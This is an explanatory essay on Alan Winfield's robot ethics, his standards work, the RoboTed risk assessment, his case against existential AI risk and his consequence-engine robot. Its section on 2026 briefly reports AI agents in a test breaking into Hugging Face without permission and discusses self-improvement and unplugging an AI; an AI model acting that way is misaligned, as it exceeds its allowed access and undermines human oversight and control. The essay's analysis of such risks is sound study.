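# Alan Winfield on robot ethics and the fear of a Frankenstein AI

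## Who is Alan Winfield, and what does he mean by robot ethics?

Alan Winfield (born 1956) is a British engineer and Professor of Robot Ethics at the University of the West of England (UWE) in Bristol, where he co-founded the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. He builds robots, and since about 2010 he has also helped write principles and standards for the people who make and sell them. He wrote in the Guardian in 2014 that AI would not become a Frankenstein's monster, and in 2025 he still denied that AI itself threatens human existence. He worries instead about how people design AI, what they sell, and who is responsible for the harm, which is roughly what he means by robot ethics.

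### From communications engineering to ethics

Winfield's first field was telecommunications. According to his profile at UWE Bristol, he took a doctorate in digital communications at the University of Hull in 1984, co-founded and led a company called APD Communications, and moved to UWE in 1992. His doctoral thesis was on error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message that noise has damaged.

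At Bristol, Winfield worked for years on swarm robotics, in which many simple robots do together what none could do alone. He and his colleague Jan Dyre Bjerknes tested a common assumption among engineers, that swarms are robust by default because losing one robot hardly matters. They deliberately introduced faults into a swarm that had to travel as a group towards a beacon. A robot that failed completely did little damage, but one whose motors failed while its signalling still worked did much more, because the others kept treating it as a member of the group and it held them in place. With faults of that kind, the swarm's reliability fell quickly as the swarm grew. The research began with a list of the ways a robot can fail and the effect of each failure, and Winfield's later method for finding ethical risks is structured in much the same way.

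He also ran experiments in artificial culture, in which robots copied one another's movements imperfectly and the researchers watched how the behaviours changed as they spread. In the Autonomous Robot Evolution project, he and colleagues at other universities set out to breed robots, evolving the designs in software and printing the bodies by machine. He came to ethics late. "When I was young I did not care," he told an interviewer in Elektor's *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics*. Only the technology fascinated him then, and he gradually began to notice how electronics affects society.

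Winfield wrote *Robotics: A Very Short Introduction* (2012) and keeps a blog, where he collected ethical principles that various bodies had proposed. Robohub republished the list in 2019 as *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI*. The Bristol Robotics Laboratory's *Robot Ethics* page notes his written evidence to Parliament's 2016 inquiry into robotics and AI. That year he also joined the Global Initiative on ethics run by the IEEE, the international engineers' association. He chaired the group responsible for the general principles in the initiative's main publication, *Ethically Aligned Design*, a discussion document in which more than a thousand volunteers set out over 100 ethical issues and recommendations. He later chaired the working group for IEEE 7001, a standard on transparency. He has served on the editorial boards of *AI and Ethics* and the *Journal of Experimental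 and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026) lists his posts in March 2026, besides his UWE chair, as visiting professor at York, associate fellow of the Cambridge Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and chair of the advisory board of Oxford's Responsible Technology Institute.

### Ethics for people and ethics for robots

Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, describes robot ethics as ethics for humans and machine ethics as ethics for robots. Whether a toy company should sell a talking bear that records children is a question in robot ethics. Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that choose their own actions by ethical criteria, such as a bear that works out for itself when to keep a child's secret.

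Winfield has worked on both robot ethics and machine ethics, and thinks robot ethics is much more pressing. Companies are already developing driverless cars, assisted-living robots and smart toys, so careless design could cause harm now. Machine ethics is still basic research by a small group of scholars, and in 2025 he knew of no ethical robot in real-world use. Another, more practical reason to focus on robot ethics is that it has a large community already making progress on standards and policy.

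The line between the ethics of designers and the ethics of machines is not always clear. In *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics*, Winfield and Marina Jirotka (2018), an Oxford computer scientist and frequent collaborator of his, grant that driverless cars are moral agents "by default", since their decisions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone designed ethics into them. They conclude that designers should at least build every robot and AI to avoid unethical outcomes, which is still within robot ethics because the duty falls on designers. They add that a machine able to reason about ethics would probably need more human oversight because of the possible consequences of a wrong choice.

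### The Principles of Robotics

Winfield's route into the subject began at a retreat in September 2010, which two British funding bodies organised: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC). The participants came from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. Their five rules went online in 2011 and appeared in print six years later, as Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, with Winfield among the fourteen authors. In substance the rules are these:

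1. Robots are multi-use tools. Nobody should design one solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply, as far as practicable, with existing law and rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should use processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
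5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and rejected them. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm, but no robot could know every way a person might be harmed. The group's more basic objection was that Asimov addressed his laws to robots, when laws should apply to the people who design and use robots.

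Boden and colleagues hold that when a robot breaks the law, the fault always lies with one or more humans, though not necessarily the designer. A user may make the robot do something no designer foresaw, and a parent who buys a robot toy may have a duty to supervise the child. To make the fifth rule workable, they suggest a register like the British one for cars, which would give an injured person a starting point for finding out who is responsible. The designer and user could still share the fault.

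They found the deception rule the hardest to word. They did not object to a robot toy that gives comfort, or even the impression of intelligence. They feared that once a lonely owner had grown attached to the toy, the manufacturer could claim that it had needs and charge the owner to meet them. So they thought anyone who deals with a robot should be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it is.

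Winfield helped to organise a workshop in Sheffield in April 2016 that reviewed the Principles. Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical principles of robotics*, report that the participants discussed fourteen commentaries, adopted nine of fourteen proposed amendments and reflections by majority vote, and agreed unanimously that the Principles needed amending through a thorough and inclusive process. The version printed in 2017 still kept the 2011 text, with minor corrections.

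Prescott (2017), who chaired the workshop, wrote the most probing of the commentaries, *Robots are not just tools*. He accepts that most current robots are little more than tools, but objects to concluding that robots must always be so. He distinguishes what a robot is from how people see it, and argues that the Principles cover only the case where robots are just tools and people see them that way unless a designer misleads them. But people read motives into triangles moving in a cartoon, and owners have mourned their Aibo robot dogs, so seeing that a robot is a machine may not stop people from bonding with it. He also warns that the conviction that AI is just a tool could keep people from noticing the first signs of an AI that improves itself, which bears directly on Winfield's view of existential risk. Prescott discloses that he is a director of a firm that develops companion robots.

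His point about attachment seriously weakens the fourth rule, which relies on transparency to protect the user. It weakens the second and fifth rules much less, since a manufacturer can be held responsible for a robot however its owner feels about it. Other critics questioned the details of the rules. *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception* points to a conflict between privacy and safety in care robots, where more monitoring can mean fewer accidents. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We Need To Talk About Deception*, call the fourth rule a step in the right direction but say it needs a more precise account of deception.

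### BS 8611 and ethical hazards

Principles give designers little practical guidance, and Winfield's answer was a standard. In the same month as the Sheffield workshop, the British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots. Winfield was on the working group that drafted it, and it incorporates the Principles. In the 2019 article *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, he argues that every standard, even one for toothbrushes, embodies some value and is therefore an implicit ethical standard. An explicit ethical standard addresses a stated ethical concern and is meant to remove, reduce or at least highlight the potential for harm. He thinks BS 8611 was almost certainly the first explicit ethical standard in robotics.

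It lists 20 ethical hazards in four groups (societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental) and explains how to reduce each risk and check that the measure works. The societal hazards include deception, loss of privacy, addiction and loss of employment. The definitions follow those of safety engineering. An ethical harm is anything likely to damage people's psychological well-being, or the well-being of society and the environment. A hazard is a potential source of such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

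The current edition dates from March 2023. BSI (2023) says it updates the main table and two clauses to help users identify ethical risks better. Winfield is now working with BSI on another standard, for sustainable robotics.

### A worked example: RoboTed

In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) show the method in use by assessing a robot teddy bear they invented, also called RoboTed. The bear recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs, tells stories, sings, and crawls. It has cameras for eyes and a chatbot that runs over the internet, and parents can use it as a child minder to listen, watch and speak from elsewhere. Winfield and Winkle assess it in three stages: they find the hazards, judge the risks, and change the design to reduce them.

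| Hazard | What could go wrong | Risk | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripping | Someone falls over the crawling bear | Medium | An audible crawling sound |
| Battery overheating | The battery or charger catches fire | Medium | Consumer rechargeable batteries in place of lithium-ion |
| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | A function by which RoboTed "needs to sleep" |
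| Deception | The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | A chatbot that avoids the language of feelings |
| Over-trust by the child | She cannot tell whether her parents are listening | High | A notification, and the parents' own voices, in child-minder mode |
| Over-trust by parents | They come to rely on the child minder | High | Removal of the child-minder function |
| Uncanny valley | The child fears a thing that is almost lifelike | Low | A cartoon voice, and early trials with children |
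| Weak security | Hackers take over the sensors and controls | High | Strong encryption and password protection |
| Loss of privacy | Thieves obtain images and recordings of the child | Medium | Auditable, immediate deletion of personal data |
| Lack of transparency | Nobody can reconstruct an accident | High | A secure data logger inside the bear |
| Unsustainable materials | The bear uses high-carbon materials | Medium | Sustainable sources, and wood in place of plastic |
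| Unrepairability | A single fault ends its life | Medium | Replaceable parts, especially the battery, and a repair manual |
| Unrecyclability | The bear ends up in landfill | Medium | Parts and materials that are easy to recycle |

The child's over-trust is the subtlest risk on the list because it can cause two opposite problems. She may tell the bear a secret while her parents are listening, or, when nobody is listening, confide something she wants them to know but is too embarrassed to tell them herself. Winfield and Winkle judge the consequences of the parents' over-trust so serious that the function must be removed rather than redesigned. An ordinary safety review might well have passed it, since it poses no physical danger. The data logger, a version of what Winfield calls an ethical black box, is in tension with the promise to delete personal data, so they keep its record inside the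 bear and save only the last few hours.

RoboTed was fictional, but the hazards it illustrates have appeared in real products. In a June 2025 talk, Winfield cited the case of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after reportedly becoming dependent on a Character.AI chatbot. The chatbot had reportedly held seemingly romantic conversations with him, and the assessment would keep that kind of language out of the bear.

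The method's main weakness is that a team finds only the hazards it thinks to look for. Winfield and Winkle acknowledge this, noting that the process is subjective, that there are no agreed measures for over-trust or the uncanny valley, and that the risk of psychological harm may vary with culture. Five of the hazards they identify, including weak security, are not on the list in BS 8611. They advise design teams to bring in psychologists and a broad range of users, and to repeat the exercise throughout the product's life. A later method, *EHAZOP* (2024), turns the search for hazards into a structured group workshop. The only participants in its first trial, on a humanoid assistive robot, were its five authors, so the trial is limited evidence of how the workshop would go in a company.

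### Ethical governance and trust

In their 2018 paper for the Royal Society, Winfield and Jirotka define ethical governance as the processes, culture and values that hold an organisation to the highest standards of behaviour, beyond merely running it effectively. They argue that robots and AI will deliver their benefits only if the public trusts them, and that people trust a technology when it is useful, safe and well regulated, and when someone investigates its accidents properly. Their model is the airliner, which passengers trust because of strict certification and public investigation as well as good design. In their account, ethical principles lead to standards, some of which then gain the force of regulation.

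They call ethical governance necessary for trust but do not claim that it is sufficient. Their survey evidence is weaker than their comparison with aviation. The share of Europeans with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014. It was 82% among people who had experience of robots and 60% among those who had none. These figures show that trust can fall and that people familiar with robots tend to view them more favourably, but they do not show whether people trust a well-governed company more.

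What they ask of organisations comes to five things:

- publish a code of conduct, with a way for staff to raise concerns without fear;
- train everyone in ethics and responsible innovation;
- practise responsible innovation, including an ethical risk assessment of every new product;
- be open about the process, for instance by publishing the ethics board's membership and terms of reference;
- really value ethics.

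### The charge of ethics washing

When the last item is missing, critics call the result "ethics washing". van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, describes technology firms that publish ethics guidelines to "wash away" concerns about their policies. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022) describes AI providers that adopted codes to avoid regulation, without tackling the harms. By March 2026, Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, could assume that most people knew the term. *Before and beyond trust*, on medical AI, goes further, arguing that voluntary codes have had minimal effect on what technology professionals do, and that a code gives people no reason to trust a company they do not already find trustworthy.

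Winfield and Jirotka warned in 2018 that ethical governance could be a smokescreen for what a company really values, such as shareholder returns, and they advised scepticism towards any firm that does not publish evidence of its practice. In his 2019 article on standards, Winfield listed ways a voluntary standard can gain force. Licensing authorities can require it for safety-critical systems, and governments can make it a condition of procurement contracts. Professional codes can lead engineers to press their employers to follow it. Companies may also adopt a standard to attract ethically aware customers.

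He soon lost confidence in the market. In *Ethics is the new Quality* (Robohub, 2021), the text of a talk at a BSI conference, he recalled asking his blog's readers in 2018 for examples of good ethical governance. Several replied, but none nominated an AI company. He compared ethics with quality in British manufacturing, which improved in the 1970s when everyone from the chief executive to the cleaners became responsible for it. Appointing an inspector had not been enough, and he argued that an ethics board alone would not be enough either. Competition from Japan had forced the manufacturers to change, but he said the biggest AI companies face no such pressure, "which is why regulation is both necessary and inevitable".

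That concedes most of the objection but leaves a case for voluntary standards as a first draft of binding rules. *Roboethics principles and policies in Europe and North America*, a review of the field, gives that case some support, finding that non-binding policies often pioneer ideas that governments later adopt. Winfield has pushed for binding rules himself. At a Paris conference on safe and ethical AI in February 2025, he lobbied for mandatory incident reporting, which the conference included in its call to action.

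## Why does he think AI will not become a Frankenstein's monster?

In *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster*, published in the Guardian on 9 August 2014, Winfield (2014) wrote that the doomsayers were wrong to expect ever-cleverer machines to overwhelm humanity. The newspaper's topic page, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2014), summarised his view that fears of playing god are misplaced and that people need to be cautious but can keep control. He set out his reasons at length five years later in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*.

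Winfield is arguing against the idea of the technological singularity. As he describes it, an AI as smart as people repeatedly redesigns itself to be smarter until nobody can follow how it works, and the future becomes unpredictable and in some sense out of control. He thinks people are drawn to this idea for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Some are wealthy middle-aged men who hope a benevolent super-AI will make them immortal. Others, whom he calls "Apocalypsarians", have grown up with the Golem, Frankenstein and Skynet, all versions of an old story in which man plays god and things go horribly wrong. These motives may explain why people believe in the singularity, but they don't show that the belief is wrong. His actual argument is a chain of conditions.

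### The five ifs

Winfield holds that AI endangers humanity only if all of these things happen:

1. People build human-equivalent AI.
2. That AI comes to understand fully how it works.
3. It succeeds in improving itself into a superintelligent AI.
4. The superintelligent AI starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

He calls the result improbable, though not impossible. He argues that an AI as capable as most humans would not be good enough to understand itself. It would need everything its whole design team knew, plus insights the team had missed. He also sees no reason why even an AI as smart as a very smart cognitive scientist should find it easy to improve itself. He supposes that each gain in intelligence would be harder to achieve than the last, which would slow the process. He offers no argument about resources or pulling the plug.

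He says that people who worry a great deal about such a chain commit the fallacy of "privileging the hypothesis", which means singling out one possibility for attention without enough evidence to justify it. As a result, they neglect climate change, inequality and bioterrorism. He still wants people to be "cautious and prepared", and has suggested that robotics and AI research should need ethical approval, as research on human subjects does.

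### Why human-equivalent AI seemed so far off

His argument depends mostly on the first condition. In February 2014 the Observer interviewed Ray Kurzweil, Google's new director of engineering, and headlines followed about robots outsmarting their makers by 2029. Winfield (2014) replied on his blog with *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029*, which gave several reasons for doubt. People have emotional and social intelligence as well as the kind that IQ tests measure. Human intelligence depends on having a body, and engineers do not know how to design a body and a mind together. An adult mind also takes years of development and upbringing. Faster computers will not supply what is missing, any more than a load of marble supplies the design for a cathedral. Above all, no machine could learn something, generalise it and apply it to a completely different problem. He conceded that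 a robot as smart as a person need not be conscious.

He was equally unimpressed by the excitement over Google's purchase of DeepMind that winter. He summarised the deal as "large AI Company buys small AI Company". Two years later, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

In the 2019 essay, Winfield repeats the list almost word for word but extends the forecast, saying that robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029, 2039 or 2049. He gives no new argument for the extra twenty years, and his stated confidence still covers only "within 15 years". He adds that the AI systems of the time were narrow, or very good at one thing, and that he thought the gulf between them and human-equivalent AI was as wide as the gulf between present space flight and faster-than-light travel. It might be wider, he said, because physicists at least have candidate designs for a faster-than-light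 drive that are consistent with general relativity, while nobody has a theory of general intelligence.

The lack of a theory is obvious as soon as anyone tries to measure intelligence. Winfield (2017), in *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?*, divides it into four kinds:

- Morphological intelligence is what a body contributes by its shape and materials. A gripper made from a balloon of coffee grounds, which stiffens when a pump removes the air, can pick up a wide range of objects with very little control.
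- Swarm intelligence is the collective behaviour of creatures such as ants.
- Individual intelligence covers instinctive responses and learning by trial and error.
- Social intelligence is the ability to learn from others, by imitation or instruction.

He plots the four kinds of intelligence as the arms of a star. A crocodile scores on three arms and a human on all four, but none of his example robots scores on more than two. A driverless car scores well on individual intelligence and a little for its tyres and suspension. He admits that the scores are crude guesses. He suggests that one could count the actions a robot can choose from at any moment, but it is unclear whether one action is "actuate left motor" or "navigate safely to battery recharging station".

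If intelligence comes in four kinds and none has a unit of measurement, nobody can name the year in which machines will overtake people. This is a fair objection to Kurzweil, but it also applies to Winfield's own forecast. A machine also does not need to score highly on all four kinds to be dangerous. Software with no body might do great harm through individual intelligence alone.

### The energy cost of evolving a mind

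Engineers who do not understand intelligence might still hope to create it through artificial evolution. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that once this had produced an AI, a better evolutionary algorithm would soon produce a smarter one. In a short 2014 conference paper, *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, Winfield answered that such evolution would probably take a prohibitive amount of energy.

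In artificial evolution a computer simulates a population of robots, tests how well each one performs, and breeds the next generation from the best. The total energy is therefore

E = g × p × e

where g is the number of generations, p is the size of the population and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one robot. Winfield began with a controller of about 100 artificial neurons, the same order of size as the nervous system of a nematode worm, which has 302. Evolving it might take 1,000 generations of 100 robots and keep a good desktop computer busy for ten hours, at a cost of about 9,000 kJ. That is 100,000 tests, so e is 90 joules.

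A human brain has about 85 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections between them. Winfield reckoned that simulating something this complex would take 10¹⁰ to 10¹² times as much energy as the worm-scale robot. In a blog post, *Estimating the energy cost of evolution* (Winfield, 2014), he put e for a human-scale creature at about 0.1 exajoules (EJ, 10¹⁸ joules each). He then multiplied this by a million to cover populations, generations, other species evolving alongside, and failed runs, which gave a total of 100,000 EJ. The world used about 539 EJ in 2010, so evolving a human-equivalent AI would take all the energy humanity generates in about 200 years.

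The middle step does not follow from the figures before it. Multiplying 90 joules by 10¹⁰ to 10¹² gives a result three to five orders of magnitude below 0.1 EJ:

| Quantity | Energy in proportion to complexity | Winfield's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One worm-scale robot | 90 J | 90 J |
| One human-scale creature | 9 × 10¹¹ to 9 × 10¹³ J | 10¹⁷ J (0.1 EJ) |
| A million human-scale creatures | 0.9 to 90 EJ | 100,000 EJ |
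| World energy use at the 2010 rate | 15 hours to two months | About 200 years |

Winfield had only one or two data points, all at the bottom of the scale, so he guessed how energy rises with complexity. He supposed that energy rises faster, because a more complex creature takes longer to test, so a graph of energy against complexity (on logarithmic scales) would have a gradient above 1. Reaching 0.1 EJ requires a gradient of roughly 1.25 to 1.5. But his factor of a million is generous to the optimists, because the worm-scale robot alone needed 100,000 tests, which leaves a factor of just ten for all the other species and all the failures.

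He also tried to estimate the energy natural evolution used to produce humans, and got a range of 8,000 EJ to 5.7 × 10¹² EJ. The upper bound is about 700 million times the lower bound, and the entries in his table for the lower bound multiply to about 800 EJ, not 8,000 EJ.

The developers of today's large models train one network on text that people have already written, adjusting its connections little by little, instead of breeding and discarding a million candidates. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 gigawatt-hours to train Grok 4, a model it released in July 2025. That is about 0.0011 EJ, some 90 million times less than Winfield's total. The estimate is uncertain because xAI's public statements are vague, and it covers only the final training run. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, notes that companies use many times as much computing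 on experiments and abandoned models. Even multiplying the estimate by a hundred to allow for that gives only about 0.1 EJ. Grok 4 is not a human-equivalent AI, so these figures don't show how much energy one would take, but energy use has clearly not stopped developers from making a lot of progress by training.

Winfield also has a more general conjecture that simulating a complex system always takes more energy than the system uses. (The 2019 essay uses it to argue that our universe is not a computer simulation.) The conjecture matters for AI only if a thinking machine has to simulate a brain. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Anders Sandberg replies to a similar energy argument by the physicist Lawrence Krauss, and calls it a mistake to assume that a human and a machine need the same energy for the same mental task. For example, a person might need an hour to sort a thousand items that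 a computer can sort very quickly.

### The ifs in 2026

The leading AI systems are no longer narrow. OpenAI says its model GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, do research, analyse scientific data, and build a website and check that it works. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman says artificial general intelligence (AGI) is here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports a more guarded view from the business professor Ethan Mollick, who calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged" AGI, meaning that it is very strong at some things and weak at others.

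The word "jagged" fits the measurements best. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best two averaged 65%. In November, Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of six newer models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. In *Import AI 464* (2026), Clark reports that the best success rate on complete freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Winfield's doubt about learning also has some support, since a test built on a complex board game suggests that AI still struggles to learn from experience (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

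Human-equivalent AI in Winfield's sense does not exist yet, but his comparison of it to faster-than-light travel is much less convincing now. Engineers went from Go programs to general-purpose assistants within a few years, without the theory of intelligence he thought they would need.

The same history suggests that an AI would not need to understand itself fully to improve itself, either. If people can improve an AI by experiment without fully understanding how it works, an AI might do so too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, on its own from a fairly vague prompt.

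Whether AI can improve itself without people is the most closely contested of the five. According to the same report, Anthropic said in June 2026 that nobody had achieved full self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human help, but that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". In November the evaluator METR published its latest tests of skills relevant to AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those skills are also getting harder to measure.

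However, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The human technique lets a model teach itself from its past mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, the best model achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

Winfield expected AI progress to be held back because he supposed that each step up in intelligence would be harder than the last. The evidence for this is mixed. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that AI makes engineering at the leading companies 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on other labour and on computing power for experiments. These limits are different from the one Winfield described. The best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities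 began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, but companies were also changing their training methods around then, so the index doesn't show how hard each step is in itself.

AI does not have to be superintelligent to start consuming resources. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR found in an investigation that August. The agents were a long way from threatening humanity, but they used another company's computers without permission, and in Winfield's chain nothing like that happens until an AI has improved itself beyond human level. An agent that has got into someone else's machines is also harder to unplug.

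Strictly read, his dated forecast is about robots, and it looks much more likely to hold for them than for software. Policy@Manchester (2025) argues that engineers cannot rely on data-driven AI for safety-critical decisions in robots, because any argument that it will behave correctly is only probabilistic. This concerns reliability more than intelligence, but a robot smarter than a person in Winfield's sense would have to manage both body and mind, and 2029 is close. Most of the worry is about software, where his reasons about bodies and upbringing are much weaker, and it would be rash to extend the forecast to software through 2049.

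### How improbable is "improbable"?

Winfield doesn't give a probability for any of his ifs, and without numbers the chain could support almost any conclusion. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a chance of about 3%. At 10% per step the chance is one in 100,000, and at 90% it is 59%. Almost any event looks unlikely when someone breaks it into enough steps. These steps also depend on one another, since an AI able to redesign itself would presumably be better than most at stopping people from unplugging it.

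Even a 3% chance would be alarming when the harm is the end of civilisation. Winfield took severity into account when he assessed RoboTed's child-minder function. By the same reasoning, a catastrophe can be improbable and still deserve more than modest attention.

The argument doesn't hold even if superintelligence is a long way off. Sandberg points out that people who worry about superintelligence mostly take no position on when it will arrive. They think that giving such an AI the right values is hard enough to be a problem whenever it comes. Even if Winfield is right about 2049, the risk would still be there in 2050. Sandberg adds that many people think the cautious answer is "it won't work", but that caution means allowing that it may work and checking the consequences. Winfield partly does this when he calls for us to be prepared.

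### What he worries about instead

Winfield was alarmed when large language models, the systems behind chatbots, became famous. He signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asking companies to suspend the training of powerful AI systems. In UWE Bristol's *Professor of Robot Ethics Alan Winfield shares his views on AI advancements*, he said he feared fake text, audio and video, their effect on elections, and the carbon emissions from very large models. He wanted a visible watermark on everything AI generates. He was not worried that the models were becoming more intelligent than humans, because "they have no understanding whatsoever of the outputs they generate". Even if that is true, it may not be reassuring, because a system can carry out a harmful plan without understanding it as a person would.

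In June 2025, Winfield gave a talk on AI's "dirty secrets" at the Swindon Science Cafe. He discussed the physicist Max Tegmark, who wants the United States and China to stop their own companies from building AGI, and then said, "Is there an existential threat from AI itself? No." He said he feared human stupidity much more, and he spent most of the talk on harms that are already happening.

One of them is hidden labour. He said AI is creating many jobs, but poor ones, such as labelling images for driverless cars or annotating speech. The worst is content moderation, in which contractors watch violent and abusive material for companies like Facebook. Reports describe trauma symptoms and burnout after a year. Typical pay was $28,800, while Facebook's own employees averaged more than $250,000. The size of this workforce surprised him, even though he is "an AI insider". He also described criminals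 who fake a kidnapped daughter's voice to demand a ransom, and lawyers who submit court papers citing cases an AI had made up.

The talk updated one from 2019, and some of its figures on energy and water are wrong or out of date. Winfield said that Lee Sedol burned about 170 kilocalories in a two-hour match against AlphaGo, "about 1 Watt", while the machine drew 50,000 watts. But 170 kilocalories in two hours is about 100 watts, which also matches the 9,000 kJ he gave for a person's daily energy use in his 2019 essay. AlphaGo therefore used about 500 times as much power as Lee, not 50,000 times as he wrote in the essay.

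He also cited an estimate that each exchange with ChatGPT uses about half a litre of water. Ostrovsky puts the energy for a 100-word message to a free chatbot at 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. At the water-use rates Epoch AI applied to Grok 4, which cover both the data centre and a gas-fired power supply, that much energy would take about 1.4 millilitres of water, some 350 times less than the half-litre estimate. This figure is calculated from average rates, not measured, and AI agents use substantially more energy than chatbots.

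His figure for training is far too low for a recent model. He quoted 700,000 litres of water for GPT-3, while Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used about 750 million litres and emitted as much carbon as more than 10,000 Americans do in a year. Ostrovsky reports that, as of mid-2026, AI accounts for only a few per cent of American electricity use, but that data centres' power needs have been roughly doubling every year and that the gas turbines that powered Grok 4's training have polluted the air in nearby parts of Memphis.

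## Can a robot be built to act ethically, and should it be?

Until 2014 Winfield thought it impossible to build a robot that chooses its actions by ethical rules, but then he built one. In a keynote at Cranfield University in June 2025, he said he changed his mind after thinking about a simple good deed. If you see someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement, you will probably stop them. To do that, you have to be a good person, but you also have to predict that they will fall and that you can prevent it. Roboticists already made such predictions with simulators, which they use to try out a robot's code before running it on the real machine. Winfield's idea was to put a simulator inside the robot.

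### Four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor set out four kinds of ethical agent in 2006, and Winfield uses them to explain what he was trying to build:

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose use has ethical consequences, such as a kitchen knife.
- An implicit ethical agent has a design that avoids unethical outcomes. Winfield's example is an airline's blunt plastic knife.
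- An explicit ethical agent uses ethical reasoning to choose what it does.
- A full ethical agent can make moral judgements and justify them. The only ones we know of are adult humans of sound mind.

Winfield wanted to build an explicit ethical agent. Allen, Smit and Wallach described two main ways to do this in 2005. In the top-down approach, designers choose ethical rules and program them in. In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns right from wrong, for instance from examples. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), which Winfield co-wrote, uses the labels this way. His 2025 notes swap them, as does *Machine Ethics*, a 2019 paper by Winfield, Michael and colleagues in the Proceedings of the IEEE. He therefore calls his own robots bottom-up, although they follow programmed rules and are top-down in the original sense. GenEth, by Michael and Susan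 Anderson, is bottom-up in that sense because it works out ethical principles from cases that ethicists have judged.

### How the consequence engine works

Winfield calls the simulator and the machinery around it a consequence engine. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and goes through the same steps every half second:

1. A tracking system supplies the position, speed and direction of the robot and of everyone near it.
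2. The engine sets up a simulation to match. This contains a world model with the hazards and some physics, models of the other people or robots, and a self-model, which is a simulated body run by an exact copy of the real controller.
3. It simulates one possible action, looking ten seconds ahead, then resets the simulation and tries the next, until it has tried about 30.
4. It scores the outcome of each action for the robot and for everyone else, from 0 (safe) to 10 (very dangerous).
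5. A set of rules uses the scores to decide which actions the real controller may take.

Suppose a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has only four possible actions. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, give these scores:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
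| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

Under the rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here the person's scores differ, so the robot moves ahead and to the right, even though it could stay perfectly safe by standing still.

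Winfield's rule closely matches Asimov's first law, including the clause about allowing harm through inaction. It avoids the objection behind the Principles of Robotics, that no robot could foresee every harm, because it covers only one physical danger, which the programmers put into the simulation. In his August 2014 blog post *On internal models part 2*, Winfield called the result "minimally ethical" and did not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense.

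The 2025 notes describe the choice slightly differently, as the action with the lowest combined score. Ahead right, with a total of 8, is the choice under both rules, but the rules can lead to different actions. If the robot had to choose between destroying itself to save the person completely (10 + 0) and staying safe while she took a minor knock (0 + 4), it would destroy itself under the 2014 rule but stay safe under the combined score.

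### The 2014 trials

Winfield, Blum and Liu tested the consequence engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a virtual square with sides of 60 cm. One robot had the engine. The others stood in for humans and could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole.

The ethical robot's simulator ran on a laptop because the e-puck's own computer was not powerful enough. A motion-tracking system supplied the positions, and the hole was already in the world model, so the trials tested how the robot chose an action but not whether it could recognise danger for itself. According to the 2019 paper, perceiving risk accurately is difficult even in controlled settings.

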